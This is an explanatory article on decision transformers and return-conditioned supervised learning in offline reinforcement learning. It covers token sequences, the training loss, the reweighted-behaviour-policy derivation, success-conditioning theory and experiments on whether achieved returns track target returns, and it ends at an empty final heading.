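# Decision transformers and return conditioning: imitation of high-return behaviour or maximisation of return?

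## Returns, imitation and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward. It usually aims to find a rule of behaviour that makes the expected total reward as high as possible. A decision transformer approaches the same problems through prediction. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network of the kind behind language models on records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that followed. To make the network act, a user gives it a large total as input. This approach is called return conditioning. A model trained this way may act to maximise reward, or may only imitate behaviour that happened to earn a lot of it, and these can lead to different actions.

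### A game of two rounds

A two-round game illustrates most of the vocabulary. In each round the player makes one of three moves: *take*, which always gives 4 points; *draw*, which gives 10 points with a probability of one in five and otherwise nothing; or *pass*, which gives nothing. The state describes the player's situation before the move, which here is just the round number. The move is the action, and the points it earns are the reward. A complete run of states, actions and rewards is an episode, or trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of rewards from that step to the end. A player who draws and wins in round one, then takes in round two, has a return of 14. The return-to-go is 14 at the start of round one and 4 at the start of round two.

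A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Taking twice earns 8 every time. One take and one draw earn 6 on average, and two draws earn 4 on average, although two draws also produce the highest return the game allows, 20, once in 25 games. Reinforcement learning in its standard form looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

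where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In this game that policy is to take twice. (Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. The decision transformer does without one.)

In the offline setting, the learner cannot play and has only a record of games that other people played. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines this setting as learning from a fixed dataset with no further access to the environment, and calls the unknown policy that produced the data the behaviour policy. This policy is often a mixture, since different people play differently. An online learner can play its own games and try a move to see what it earns. Offline learning is attractive because large logs already exist in fields such as robotics and driving, but these logs contain no evidence about actions that nobody took.

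### Cloning, values and gradients

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on the recorded actions. The learner adjusts its policy to maximise $\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the summed log-probability of each recorded action $a_t$ in its state $s_t$. This objective measures only agreement with the recorded actions, so erasing every score from the notebook would not change the result. If the strangers tossed a coin each round to choose between taking and drawing, a perfect clone does the same and averages 6 points, however many games the notebook holds. Cloning is stable and well understood, but the policy it learns is only as good as the people or programs it copies.

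A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. Dynamic programming computes such values backwards from the end. In round two a take is worth 4 and a draw is worth 2, a fifth of 10, so a player who moves well can expect 4 from that round. In round one a take is therefore worth 4 + 4 = 8, a draw 2 + 4 = 6 and a pass 0 + 4 = 4. The general rule is the Bellman equation,

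$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

which sets the value $Q$ of action $a$ in state $s$ to its expected reward plus the value of the best action $a'$ in the state $s'$ that follows. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, draws the line between exact dynamic programming, which needs the game's probabilities in advance, and reinforcement learning, which estimates the same values from sampled moves. Q-learning is the best-known method of the sampling kind. Its training objective rewards estimates that agree with this equation, and the policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. A lucky draw enters the average at its proper weight of one in five. The danger lies in the estimates themselves: offline, nobody can play the move to correct an estimate that is too high, and picking the highest estimate tends to pick out the errors. Chen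 and colleagues conjecture that this is why offline value methods need some built-in pessimism. Their main rival in the experiments, conservative Q-learning (CQL), has it.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises $J$, using a table of values only as a helper, if at all. The learner plays with its current policy and makes each action more likely in proportion to how much better than average it turned out. The coin-tossing player averages 6 per game. Games that open with a winning draw earn 13 on average, which is 7 above the mean, and those that open with a losing draw earn 3, which is 3 below it. One draw in five wins, so the net push on drawing is 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1, and the player draws less often. The objective is expected return itself. A single lucky game can push the policy the wrong way, but the luck averages out over many games. Because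 the basic method needs so much fresh play, it suits online learning better than learning from a notebook.

### The benchmarks

Fu and colleagues built D4RL from fixed datasets for simulated tasks (running robots, mazes, a robotic hand, driving) and the simulators needed to test a policy after training. A policy's score is its average return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 1% of the experience recorded from a game-playing agent as it learned, or 500,000 of 50 million transitions. Atari scores are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a professional human gamer scores 100.

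D4RL scores are calculated as 100 × (average return − random return) / (expert return − random return). *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formula. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it gives a random return of −280 and an expert return of 12,135, so one point is about 124 units of return. The running tasks come in several versions, which differ in the source of their data. "Medium" data come from a single half-trained policy, which according to Chen and colleagues reaches about a third of the expert's score. "Medium-replay" data are everything an agent recorded on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert data in equal parts. These differences matter a great deal for any method that imitates, because they determine how much good behaviour there is to copy.

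### Where return conditioning came from

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed swapping the roles of rewards and actions. A value function predicts reward from an action, whereas his network takes a desired reward and a time limit and outputs an action. It can train on any stretch of past experience, good or bad, because each is a correct example of how to obtain the reward that was received in the time it took. A single run of 1,000 steps therefore yields roughly half a million examples.

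Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working online algorithm in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest version, with few enough states to count, the model takes all recorded stretches that began in state $s$, lasted $h$ steps and earned a return of $d$, and assigns each action a probability equal to the share of those stretches that began with it. When there are too many states, a neural network replaces the counting. The paper states that the method does not formally maximise expected return. Srivastava and colleagues steered it towards high returns with additions from outside the training objective. They kept only the best episodes in memory, then asked for returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it.

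Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm from the other direction, starting with maximisation. They asked for the distribution over episodes $\tau$ and returns $Z$ with the highest expected return, on condition that it stays close to the distribution $p_\mu$ that produced the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each episode by $\exp(Z/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the condition is, and it splits into two parts:

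$$p^*(\tau \mid Z)\propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\mu(Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta).$$

The left-hand part imitates the behaviour in the data among episodes with a given return. Only the right-hand part, the choice of which return to ask for, favours higher reward. To get from episodes to actions, the paper also assumes that conditioning on a return leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged, which is harmless in a game without chance but much less so in one with random draws. In the offline experiments, the version conditioned on returns did only about as well as behaviour cloning. A variant did better than the behaviour policy, but it conditioned on the advantage (how much better an action turned out than a value function had predicted), so it reintroduced part of standard reinforcement learning.

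The decision transformer revived the return-conditioned version in 2021 by giving the network recent history instead of a single state. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) soon placed it within a wider family of methods that turn reinforcement learning into imitation. The learner copies all the data with a label attached (conditional imitation), copies only selected episodes (filtered), or copies the better episodes more strongly (weighted).

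### Three readings and three tests

Accounts of what these models do vary, sometimes within one paper. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the decision transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions" and also that it generates actions which achieve the desired return. Later they ask whether it merely clones a subset of the data. The method in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is to set the reward input to its maximum "to obtain the best action". Srivastava and colleagues instead judge upside-down agents by whether they correctly follow a large variety of commands.

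The question involves three separate claims about what the model does. *Reproduction* means that the model's action probabilities are those of the record, restricted to episodes that ended with a high return. *Matching* means that it acts to bring the return as close as possible to the target return, the number the user supplies, whether that number is high or low. *Maximisation* means that it finds the policy with the highest expected return. All three lead to the same behaviour in a game without chance if the record includes the best possible episode and the target equals that episode's return. We cannot distinguish them by a good score on such a task, but we can with three tests.

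Imitating the highest-return games can reproduce choices that succeeded only by luck. Suppose the best games in the notebook, with a return of 14, all belong to strangers who drew first, won, and then took. Reproducing them means opening with a draw, which earns 6 on average. A maximiser also counts the strangers who drew and lost, so it takes twice for 8. Under matching, the choice depends on the target. For 8 the model takes twice, while for 14 it has to draw at least once and will usually miss the target. Schmidhuber's original proposal discussed how to keep the learner from being "misled by a few lucky past experiences".

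One way to test whether a learner does more than imitate is to check whether its average return exceeds that of the best recorded episode. Suppose the data contain only two kinds of episode, "take then pass" and "pass then take", each with a return of 4. Copying either one, or an even blend of the two, averages 4. A maximiser joins the first half of one to the second half of the other, taking both times, and earns 8. Fu and colleagues call this stitching, and they included maze tasks in D4RL to test for it. In these tasks, the learner has to combine recorded routes from A to B and from B to C into a route from A to C. The comparison has to use average returns because, where chance plays a part, any policy will sometimes beat the record by luck.

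Whether a higher target brings a higher return depends on what the model does. A model that maximises return earns 8 whatever the target. A model that matches the target earns 4 for a target of 4 and 8 for a target of 8, but in this game its average falls to 4 for a target of 20, because reaching 20 requires drawing twice. A model that reproduces recorded behaviour can follow the target only within the range of recorded returns, because it has nothing to copy above that range. A return that rises with the target is therefore compatible with both matching and reproduction, and telling them apart requires targets above any return in the data.

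## How a decision transformer is trained and run, and what policy results

A short probability calculation gives the policy that a decision transformer would learn with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In each state, this policy takes actions in the same proportions as they occur in the recorded cases where the target return followed. This is reproduction in the sense defined above. Whether the policy also achieves the target return depends on how much of the recorded outcome was due to chance.

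### An episode as a sequence of tokens

A transformer takes a sequence of items, called tokens, and computes an output for each. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words. Chen and colleagues turn each step of an episode into three tokens, the return-to-go, the state and the action:

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T), \qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

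The model's input sequence does not include rewards, because the aim is to choose actions based on the reward still to come, and a reward token would only record past reward.

Suppose the game from the previous section lasts four rounds, and that one recorded player took, passed, drew and won, then took again.

| Round | Return-to-go | State | Action | Reward (not a token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
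| 1 | 18 | round 1 | take | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | round 2 | pass | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | round 3 | draw | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | round 4 | take | 4 |

Read row by row, the first three entries after each round number give twelve tokens: 18, round 1, take, 14, round 2, pass, 14, round 3, draw, 4, round 4, take. The programmer adds the return-to-go labels after the whole episode is recorded, because a label such as the 18 in round one depends on rewards the player has not yet earned. The third row records that a player with two rounds left drew and earned 14 over those rounds. It does not show that drawing was wise, and it leaves out the players who drew in round three and lost, whose rows have other labels.

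The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the order of tokens within a step as a convention that varies slightly between implementations. All implementations must keep future rewards, states and actions out of the input when the network predicts an action. The return-to-go is a deliberate exception, because it gives the network the sum of the future rewards, though not when they arrive or what causes them.

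Two successive return tokens differ only by the reward received between them (18 − 14 = 4 in round one), so only the latest gives information about the future. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the older return tokens are redundant. They removed all return tokens from the sequence and used the latest return-to-go to adjust the network's output directly. This shortened the input by a third, and the simplified model outperformed the original on the D4RL running tasks.

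Their argument assumes that past rewards add nothing to what past states and actions reveal about the present situation. That is enough for choosing good actions, but predicting recorded actions also requires that the people or programs that produced the data did not react to past rewards in ways that the states and actions fail to show. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) state this condition explicitly in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A player who draws again after every win would violate it, because the round number does not show who won.

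### The network

The model receives only the last $K$ steps of the episode, which make $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for the running tasks, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong. With $K=2$, the input for the decision in round four of the example would be 14, round 3, draw, 4, round 4.

The network first converts each token into a vector of fixed length, called its embedding. It learns a separate linear layer for each of the three kinds of token, so returns and states, for example, pass through different weights. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector to a standard size. Atari states are images, so a convolutional network replaces the linear layer for them.

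The vectors do not yet indicate when things happened. A language model usually indicates order by adding a learned vector for each position in the text. The decision transformer instead adds one for each timestep of the episode, and the three tokens of a step share it. In the example, 14, round 3 and draw all receive the vector for timestep three, even if the input window begins at that step.

The tokens then pass through a GPT network, a stack of layers that each let tokens draw on one another through self-attention. In such a layer, token $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every token $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. (This value is a vector of numbers and has nothing to do with a value function.) The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

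$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\operatorname{softmax}\big(\{\langle q_i,k_{j'}\rangle\}_{j'\le i}\big)_j\; v_j .$$

The inner product $\langle q_i,k_j\rangle$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions, and the softmax turns these products into positive weights that add up to one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer can use these weights to link a return directly to a distant state that helped produce it, whereas dynamic programming has to pass values back one step at a time.

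The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The output at "round 3" can therefore use the return-to-go of 14 and everything earlier in the window, but not the draw that followed. Without the mask, the network could get a perfect training score by copying the answer from its input. The mask prevents this, so one pass over the sequence can produce a prediction for every step in the window without using that step's answer.

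These networks are tiny compared with language models. For the running tasks, Chen and colleagues used three layers, one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) per layer, and embeddings of 128 numbers. The Atari models had six layers and eight heads per layer.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the history mattered in Atari. When they cut the context to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, but only from 15.1 to 13.6 in Qbert. This was unexpected because each input already contained several video frames, which are usually enough for choosing an action. They hypothesise that the data come from many different policies and that the preceding steps help the network identify which one produced the current sequence. The 2026 results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since their model kept past observations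 and actions and performed no worse without past returns. However, they tested it on other tasks, so the comparison is loose.

### The loss

In each training update, the program draws windows of $K$ steps from the recorded episodes, has the network predict the action at every step, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. For the running tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 100,000 updates with 64 windows each.

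The network predicts $a_t$ from its output at the state token $s_t$, the last token before the action. (The paper's pseudocode uses the outputs labelled "actions" instead. Taken literally, with the token order given above, this would defeat the mask, because each token may attend to itself and the input would therefore contain the action being predicted.) When actions come from a short list of moves, as in Atari, the error is the cross-entropy, $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid\cdot)$, which is small when the network gives the recorded action a high probability. When an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the error is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

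States and returns serve only as inputs. Chen and colleagues also tried training the network to predict them, and found no improvement in performance.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the loss for the whole family of return-conditioned methods as

$$\hat L(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi\big(a_t\mid s_t,\,g(\tau)\big),$$

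where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $g(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$. The decision transformer fits this form if $s_t$ stands for the whole history up to step $t$, including past rewards. Given the rewards so far, the return of the full episode and the return-to-go carry the same information, since they differ by a known amount.

The return enters this loss only as an input to the action prediction, so a step from an episode that earned 0 counts as much as a step from one that earned 18. A policy gradient, by contrast, weights each action by its outcome.

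The training objective does not depend on 18 being more than 14. If every return in the data were replaced with its own arbitrary code word, such as "red" for 18 and "blue" for 14, the lowest achievable loss and the best prediction for each label would stay the same. However, a network that generalises between nearby numbers could no longer apply what it learned about a return of 14 to a return of 15.

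The preference for high returns has to come from outside the model when it acts, as in Kumar and colleagues' derivation. Chen and colleagues' introductory example shows this. The model has to find the shortest path through a network of 20 nodes. They trained it on 1,000 random walks of ten steps, and here they did let it predict its own return tokens. Without any adjustment, it would have predicted returns typical of random walks. To get short paths, they multiplied the predicted probability of each path length $k$ by $(11-k)^{10}$. The preference for short paths comes from this factor, which is about 110 times larger for a path of three steps than for one of six.

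### Acting on a target return

To run the trained model, the user supplies a target return in the place where the recorded return-to-go stood during training. Chen and colleagues mostly took an expert's return or the highest one in the data. The loop then has four steps:

1. Give the model the target return and the current state, after as much of the history as fits into the context.
2. Carry out the action that it outputs.
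3. Subtract the reward received from the target.
4. Append the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, and repeat until the episode ends.

Suppose the user of the four-round game asks for 18. The first input is 18, round 1. If the model takes and receives 4, the target drops to 14, and the next input is 18, round 1, take, 14, round 2. If the model then draws and loses, the target stays at 14 with two rounds left. A winning draw in round 3 lowers the target to 4, and a take in round 4 lowers it to 0, so the episode's total return is the 18 the user requested.

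The subtraction keeps the inputs in the form they had during training, when each return-to-go equalled the previous one minus the reward in between. In training, however, the return-to-go was calculated from the rewards that followed in a finished episode. When the model is run, those rewards have not yet occurred, so the return-to-go is a target for them.

The draw in round three could also have lost. The model would then have entered the last round with a target of 14, although no move in the game earns more than 10. No recorded player was in this position, so the data contain no correct action for it. The network would still output an action, as it does for any input.

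The program's response to the target return comes entirely from the frequencies that the network learned. The loop contains no search, and the program does not compare the available actions by their likely results or compute a value for any of them.

### The policy that unlimited data would give

To find out what those frequencies are, suppose that the data are endless and that the network can represent any rule. Take all the recorded steps in state $s$, from episodes with return $g$. Among them, the behaviour policy, written $\beta$, chose each action $a$ with some frequency $P_\beta(a\mid s,g)$. The average loss on these steps is

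$$-\sum_a P_\beta(a\mid s,g)\,\log\pi(a\mid s,g),$$

and it is lowest when $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ equals $P_\beta(a\mid s,g)$ for every action. Any other choice adds a positive amount, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A perfectly trained model therefore reports how often each action occurred among the episodes with that return.

The second step is Bayes' rule. The probability that an episode in state $s$ continues with action $a$ and also ends with return $g$ is $P_\beta(a\mid s)\,P_\beta(g\mid s,a)$. Dividing by the probability of $g$ in that state gives the share of action $a$. When the model acts, the user's target takes the place of $g$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write it as $f(s)$, since it changes with the rewards received so far, and obtain

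$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\cdot\frac{P_\beta\big(f(s)\mid s,a\big)}{P_\beta\big(f(s)\mid s\big)}.$$

The factor $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of the return that followed. If the behaviour policy never took an action in that state, the resulting policy also gives it zero probability, however good it might be. If several players contributed to the data and $s$ includes the history, this factor already reflects which of them the history resembles.

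The numerator is the probability that the episode ended with exactly the target return, given that the player took this action. Unlike a value in Q-learning, it is not an average return, and it assumes that the behaviour policy makes the remaining choices, mistakes included. Brandfonbrener and colleagues connect the numerator to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns after an action and not only its mean. The numerator is that distribution's density at the target return.

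The denominator is the probability of the target return in this state across all actions. It is the same for every action, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it scales their probabilities to add up to one. Actions that led to the target more often than this overall rate gain probability, and those that led to it less often lose some.

The formula multiplies each action's old probability by a ratio, so every action that ever led to the target keeps some probability. A common action of middling quality stays more likely than a rare good one unless the difference in quality is large enough to outweigh the difference in how often the behaviour policy chose them. Maximisation would instead put all the probability on the action with the largest numerator, however rarely it had been chosen. Because the numerator cannot exceed 1, reweighting can increase an action's probability by a factor of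 at most $1/P_\beta(f(s)\mid s)$. If a quarter of all episodes from a state reach the target, the model chooses no action there more than four times as often as the behaviour policy did.

When returns vary continuously, each exact value has probability zero, so Wachi and colleagues give the same formula with densities in place of probabilities. They describe the result as an importance-weighted behaviour policy. They note that the formula is undefined where the denominator is zero, as it is for the player who needs 14 points from the last round.

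### Two actions and a return of 10

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A return of 10 follows A in 20% of cases and B in 60%. The user asks for a return of 10.

Out of 1,000 recorded episodes, 900 begin with A, and 180 of these have a return of 10. The other 100 begin with B, and 60 of these have a return of 10. In total, 240 episodes (24%) have the requested return.

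| | Behaviour policy | Return of 10 follows | Divided by the 24% average | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.83 | 75% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 2.5 | 25% |

The model chooses A three times out of four, although B was three times as likely to lead to a return of 10. This is because the behaviour policy chose A nine times as often as B, so the odds of A given a return of 10 are 9 × 1/3, or three to one.

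The percentages so far are not enough to determine how well this policy performs, because they do not show why some episodes reached 10 and others did not.

Suppose the return depends only on a second move, left or right, where left always gives 10 and right always gives nothing. The players in the data went left in 20% of cases after A and 60% after B. The model applies the formula again at the second move. After A, going left has a past frequency of 0.2, a probability of 1 of reaching 10, and a denominator of 0.2, so the model goes left with probability 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1. The same calculation after B also gives 1. The model therefore reaches 10 in every episode, whichever action it starts with, and its preference for A does not lower its return. If 10 is the highest possible return, the model matches a maximiser without comparing the values of actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove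 this more generally for nearly deterministic worlds, under conditions on the data and the target.

Now suppose instead that there is no second move, and that a random draw decides the outcome after A or B. The recorded 20% and 60% are then fixed properties of the two actions. The model reaches 10 with a probability of

$$0.75\times 0.2+0.25\times 0.6=0.30.$$

This is better than the behaviour policy's 24% but half of the 60% that always choosing B would achieve. If every other episode earned nothing, the expected return would be 3 for the conditioned policy, 2.4 for the behaviour policy and 6 for always choosing B.

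All 240 episodes that the model imitates succeeded, but imitating them perfectly succeeds only 30% of the time. The episodes shared both their first actions and good luck, and a policy controls only the actions. Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that copies the actions of successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck".

More data would not help, because the percentages are already exact, and neither would a better fit. A policy that chose B three times out of four would reach 10 in half of all episodes, but its average loss on the 240 successful episodes would be 1.11, against 0.56 for the conditioned policy. Training would therefore move it back towards A and lower its success rate. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between a prediction objective and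 a control objective. Training teaches the policy to predict which action came before the outcome, but the user wants the action that makes the outcome most likely.

The 30% success rate assumes that the program samples each action from the model's probabilities. If it always took the most probable action, it would choose A every time and succeed 20% of the time, which is worse than the behaviour policy. This rule does take a maximum, but it maximises how common an action was among the successful episodes, not how well the action works.

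### How large the improvement is

The improvement from 24% to 30% is an example of a general result. Eysenbach and colleagues studied models that imitate past behaviour given an outcome, such as reaching a certain place. They showed that the probability of the outcome after an action is a value function for a reward given when the outcome occurs. The model weights the behaviour policy's action probabilities by these values. If the probabilities are exact, the resulting policy brings about the outcome at least as often as the behaviour policy did. The researchers also proved that this policy does not always bring about the outcome as often as possible.

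Russo found how much it gains. He treats the outcome as a success or a failure, which here means earning 10 or not, and asks whether imitating the successes solves any optimisation problem. It does. The policy it yields is the solution of a trust-region problem, which means that it maximises an estimate of the improvement subject to a limit on how far it may move from the old policy. The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

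$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2 .$$

In the example with a random outcome, a policy that chooses B with probability $q$ has a divergence of $(q-0.1)^2/0.09$. If the divergence is limited to 0.25, the largest permitted $q$ is 0.25, which is the share that the formula gave.

With two actions, the theorem is nearly trivial, because any shift towards the better action is the best shift within some limit. With three or more, the theorem also specifies how the probability is divided among them. The data determine the limit in both cases. Russo calls this limit the action-influence. It is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, with each action weighted by how often the behaviour policy took it. In the example, the mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the action-influence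 is 0.5 squared, or 25%.

Russo proved that three quantities are equal in every state: the action-influence, the distance between the new policy and the old one, and the relative gain from letting the new policy choose once and the old one choose thereafter. All three are 25% here, so the success rate rises from 24% to 30%. In a longer episode, the total gain can be larger because the new policy also makes the later choices. In the version of the example with a second move, the success rate rose from 24% to 100%.

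Conditioning on success therefore does maximise, but only over policies close to past behaviour, and that range narrows when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement, even though ample data would make the better action easy to identify.

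Rare actions also gain little probability in absolute terms. If the behaviour policy had chosen B only once in a hundred episodes, conditioning on a return of 10 would raise its share to just 2.9%. If the policy had never chosen B, the share would stay at zero, as Brun and Sun (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, a study of repeating the same update many times.

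The update is cautious, but when it is exact it cannot make success less likely. Success here means a return of exactly 10, the event on which the model conditions, so the guarantee does not cover the average return.

### What a real network learns

A real model, trained on finite data, only approximates the policy given by the formula. Russo bounds the resulting error. If a model's loss on the successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible loss by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Here $M$ is the worst-case ratio, across states, between how often the successful episodes visited a state and how often the exact policy visits it. In an environment without chance, $M$ is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 can change the success rate by at most ten percentage points. $M$ is larger when chance led the successful episodes into states that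 the policy rarely reaches by itself, and a low loss then guarantees less.

A model trained with squared error outputs a single action, and the output with the lowest average error is the mean of the recorded actions. Suppose A means pushing a lever to −1 and B means pushing it to +1. Conditioned on a return of 10, the frequencies are still 75% and 25%, but the model outputs 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, an action that never appears in the data. The mean may still be a good action in a running task, where recorded actions in similar situations tend to be close together, but if the data contain two distinct ways of succeeding, the mean can be neither of them.

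A network may also make too little use of the return token. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, say that a decision transformer in theory represents a family of policies, one for each target return. They tested several variants over a range of targets and found large gaps between the return requested and the return obtained. In HalfCheetah, the behaviour hardly changed with the target. If a network ignored the return token altogether, the lowest loss it could reach would be that of plain behaviour cloning. In the two-action example, it would then choose A 90% of the time, and where chance decides the outcome, it would reach 10 in 24% of episodes, as often as the players it learned from.

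## What changes when the target return is raised

A perfectly trained decision transformer imitates the recorded episodes that earned the target return. Raising the target should therefore move it from imitating poor play to imitating good play, as long as the data contain returns that high. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by running their trained models with a wide range of targets on Atari games and the medium-replay versions of the running tasks. The target and the average achieved return were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker (a simulated two-legged robot).

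An achieved return that rises with the target is evidence against maximisation but is consistent with both reproduction and matching. But later experiments found that how closely the achieved return follows the target depends heavily on the dataset. It often fails to follow the target even when the data contain that return.

### Why the target often has little effect

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) wanted a single model that could play at any chosen level, for instance as a video-game opponent for both beginners and experts. For each dataset they chose seven evenly spaced target returns, from the bottom 5% of recorded returns to the top 5%, and rescaled this range to 0–100. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the target and achieved returns.

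On medium-replay data, the decision transformer had an error of 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker, which agrees with the 2021 curves. On medium data, the errors were 36.9 for HalfCheetah and 23.6 for Walker. The HalfCheetah model did worse than a policy that didn't use the target and always landed in the middle of the range, which would have an error of 28.6. The medium data come from a single policy and most episodes earn similar returns, so the network is trained on few examples of other returns.

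Narrow data cannot be the whole explanation, because the error was 23.2 on the medium-replay data for Ant, a four-legged robot, and those data contain a wide variety of returns. The return-to-go should reach zero at the end of an episode that meets its target. For every target that Tanaka and colleagues tried on Ant, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, which means the robot kept earning reward at nearly the same rate after it had reached the target.

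They then measured the attention weights in the first layer, at the state token from which the network predicts the action. Most of the weight went to other state tokens and very little to the returns. Because the weights sum to one, more weight on the states leaves less for the returns. Wang and colleagues found that attention in HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot, was scattered across the input window, although nearby steps matter most in these tasks. It became more concentrated when they removed the return tokens. A token with a small attention weight can still contribute a large vector, so the weights are weak evidence by themselves, and changing the architecture is a better test.

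### An architecture that has to use the return

RADT, a model by Tanaka and colleagues, keeps the returns in a separate sequence and does not change the training loss. Each layer first applies self-attention to the states and actions alone, then brings in the returns in two ways.

One route is a second attention step, in which the state and action tokens produce the queries and only the return tokens produce keys and values. The weights still add up to one, but all of the weight now falls on returns. The other route uses only the return-to-go $r_j$ of the same timestep. Small networks turn it into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which change the state token $s_j$ to

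$$s_j^{\sharp}=\big(1+\gamma(r_j)\big)\otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_j)+\beta(r_j),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Action tokens go through the same step.

RADT had a lower error than the decision transformer on all twelve running datasets and all four Atari games, with average reductions of 44.6% on the running tasks and 65.5% on Atari. On Ant with medium-replay data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The Atari average depends heavily on Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7 and the decision transformer's figure has a standard error of 137. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the error barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset, and a better way of passing the return token through the model cannot make up for missing examples.

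Tanaka and colleagues also tested RADT without its extra attention step over past returns, and then without its same-step scaling. On Ant with medium-replay data, the full RADT had 15% of the decision transformer's error. This rose to 19% without the attention step and to 42% without the scaling. The larger rise without the scaling fits Wang and colleagues' argument that the latest return-to-go makes the older ones redundant. In Atari, however, the attention step mattered at least as much as the scaling. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the attention step helps where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them.

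### From the return token to the action

Joseph's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* traces the effect of the return token through a network small enough to analyse part by part. The network has one layer and two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current return-to-go and the current state. Joseph removed the layer normalisation so that each action's score is close to a sum of contributions from the network's parts.

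In this grid task, reaching a goal square earns up to 1, with less for arriving later. Hitting a wall or a moving obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode, and surviving until time runs out earns 0. A target of 0.9 therefore requires reaching the goal without a collision, a target of 0 requires avoiding both the goal and collisions, and a target of −1 requires a collision. The trained model produced all three behaviours fairly reliably.

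The network multiplies the return-to-go by a learned vector whose direction raises the score of "forward" relative to "right". A higher target therefore makes the agent favour moving forward, provided that an attention head copies the vector to the state token. When the square ahead is not empty, one of the heads attends to the state instead of copying the vector, and its output lowers the score of "forward" if the square contains an obstacle. After Joseph disabled that head, a model with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles. After he disabled the other head, a model with a target of −1 entered the goal from above, which it had not done before.

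Joseph summarises the result as learned combinations of a return, a state feature and an action. So in this network the return token switches between behaviours, much as one would expect from the reweighting formula. He offers the analysis as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence. He also found that his numerical coding of the grid (8 for a goal, 6 for an obstacle) strongly influenced what the network learned.

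The curve of achieved against requested returns was S-shaped. Achieved returns matched the targets at −1, at 0 and near 1, but not in between. Targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training because no episode can produce such a return. A target missing from the training data can therefore lie within the range of recorded returns as well as above it.

### Targets that the data do not contain

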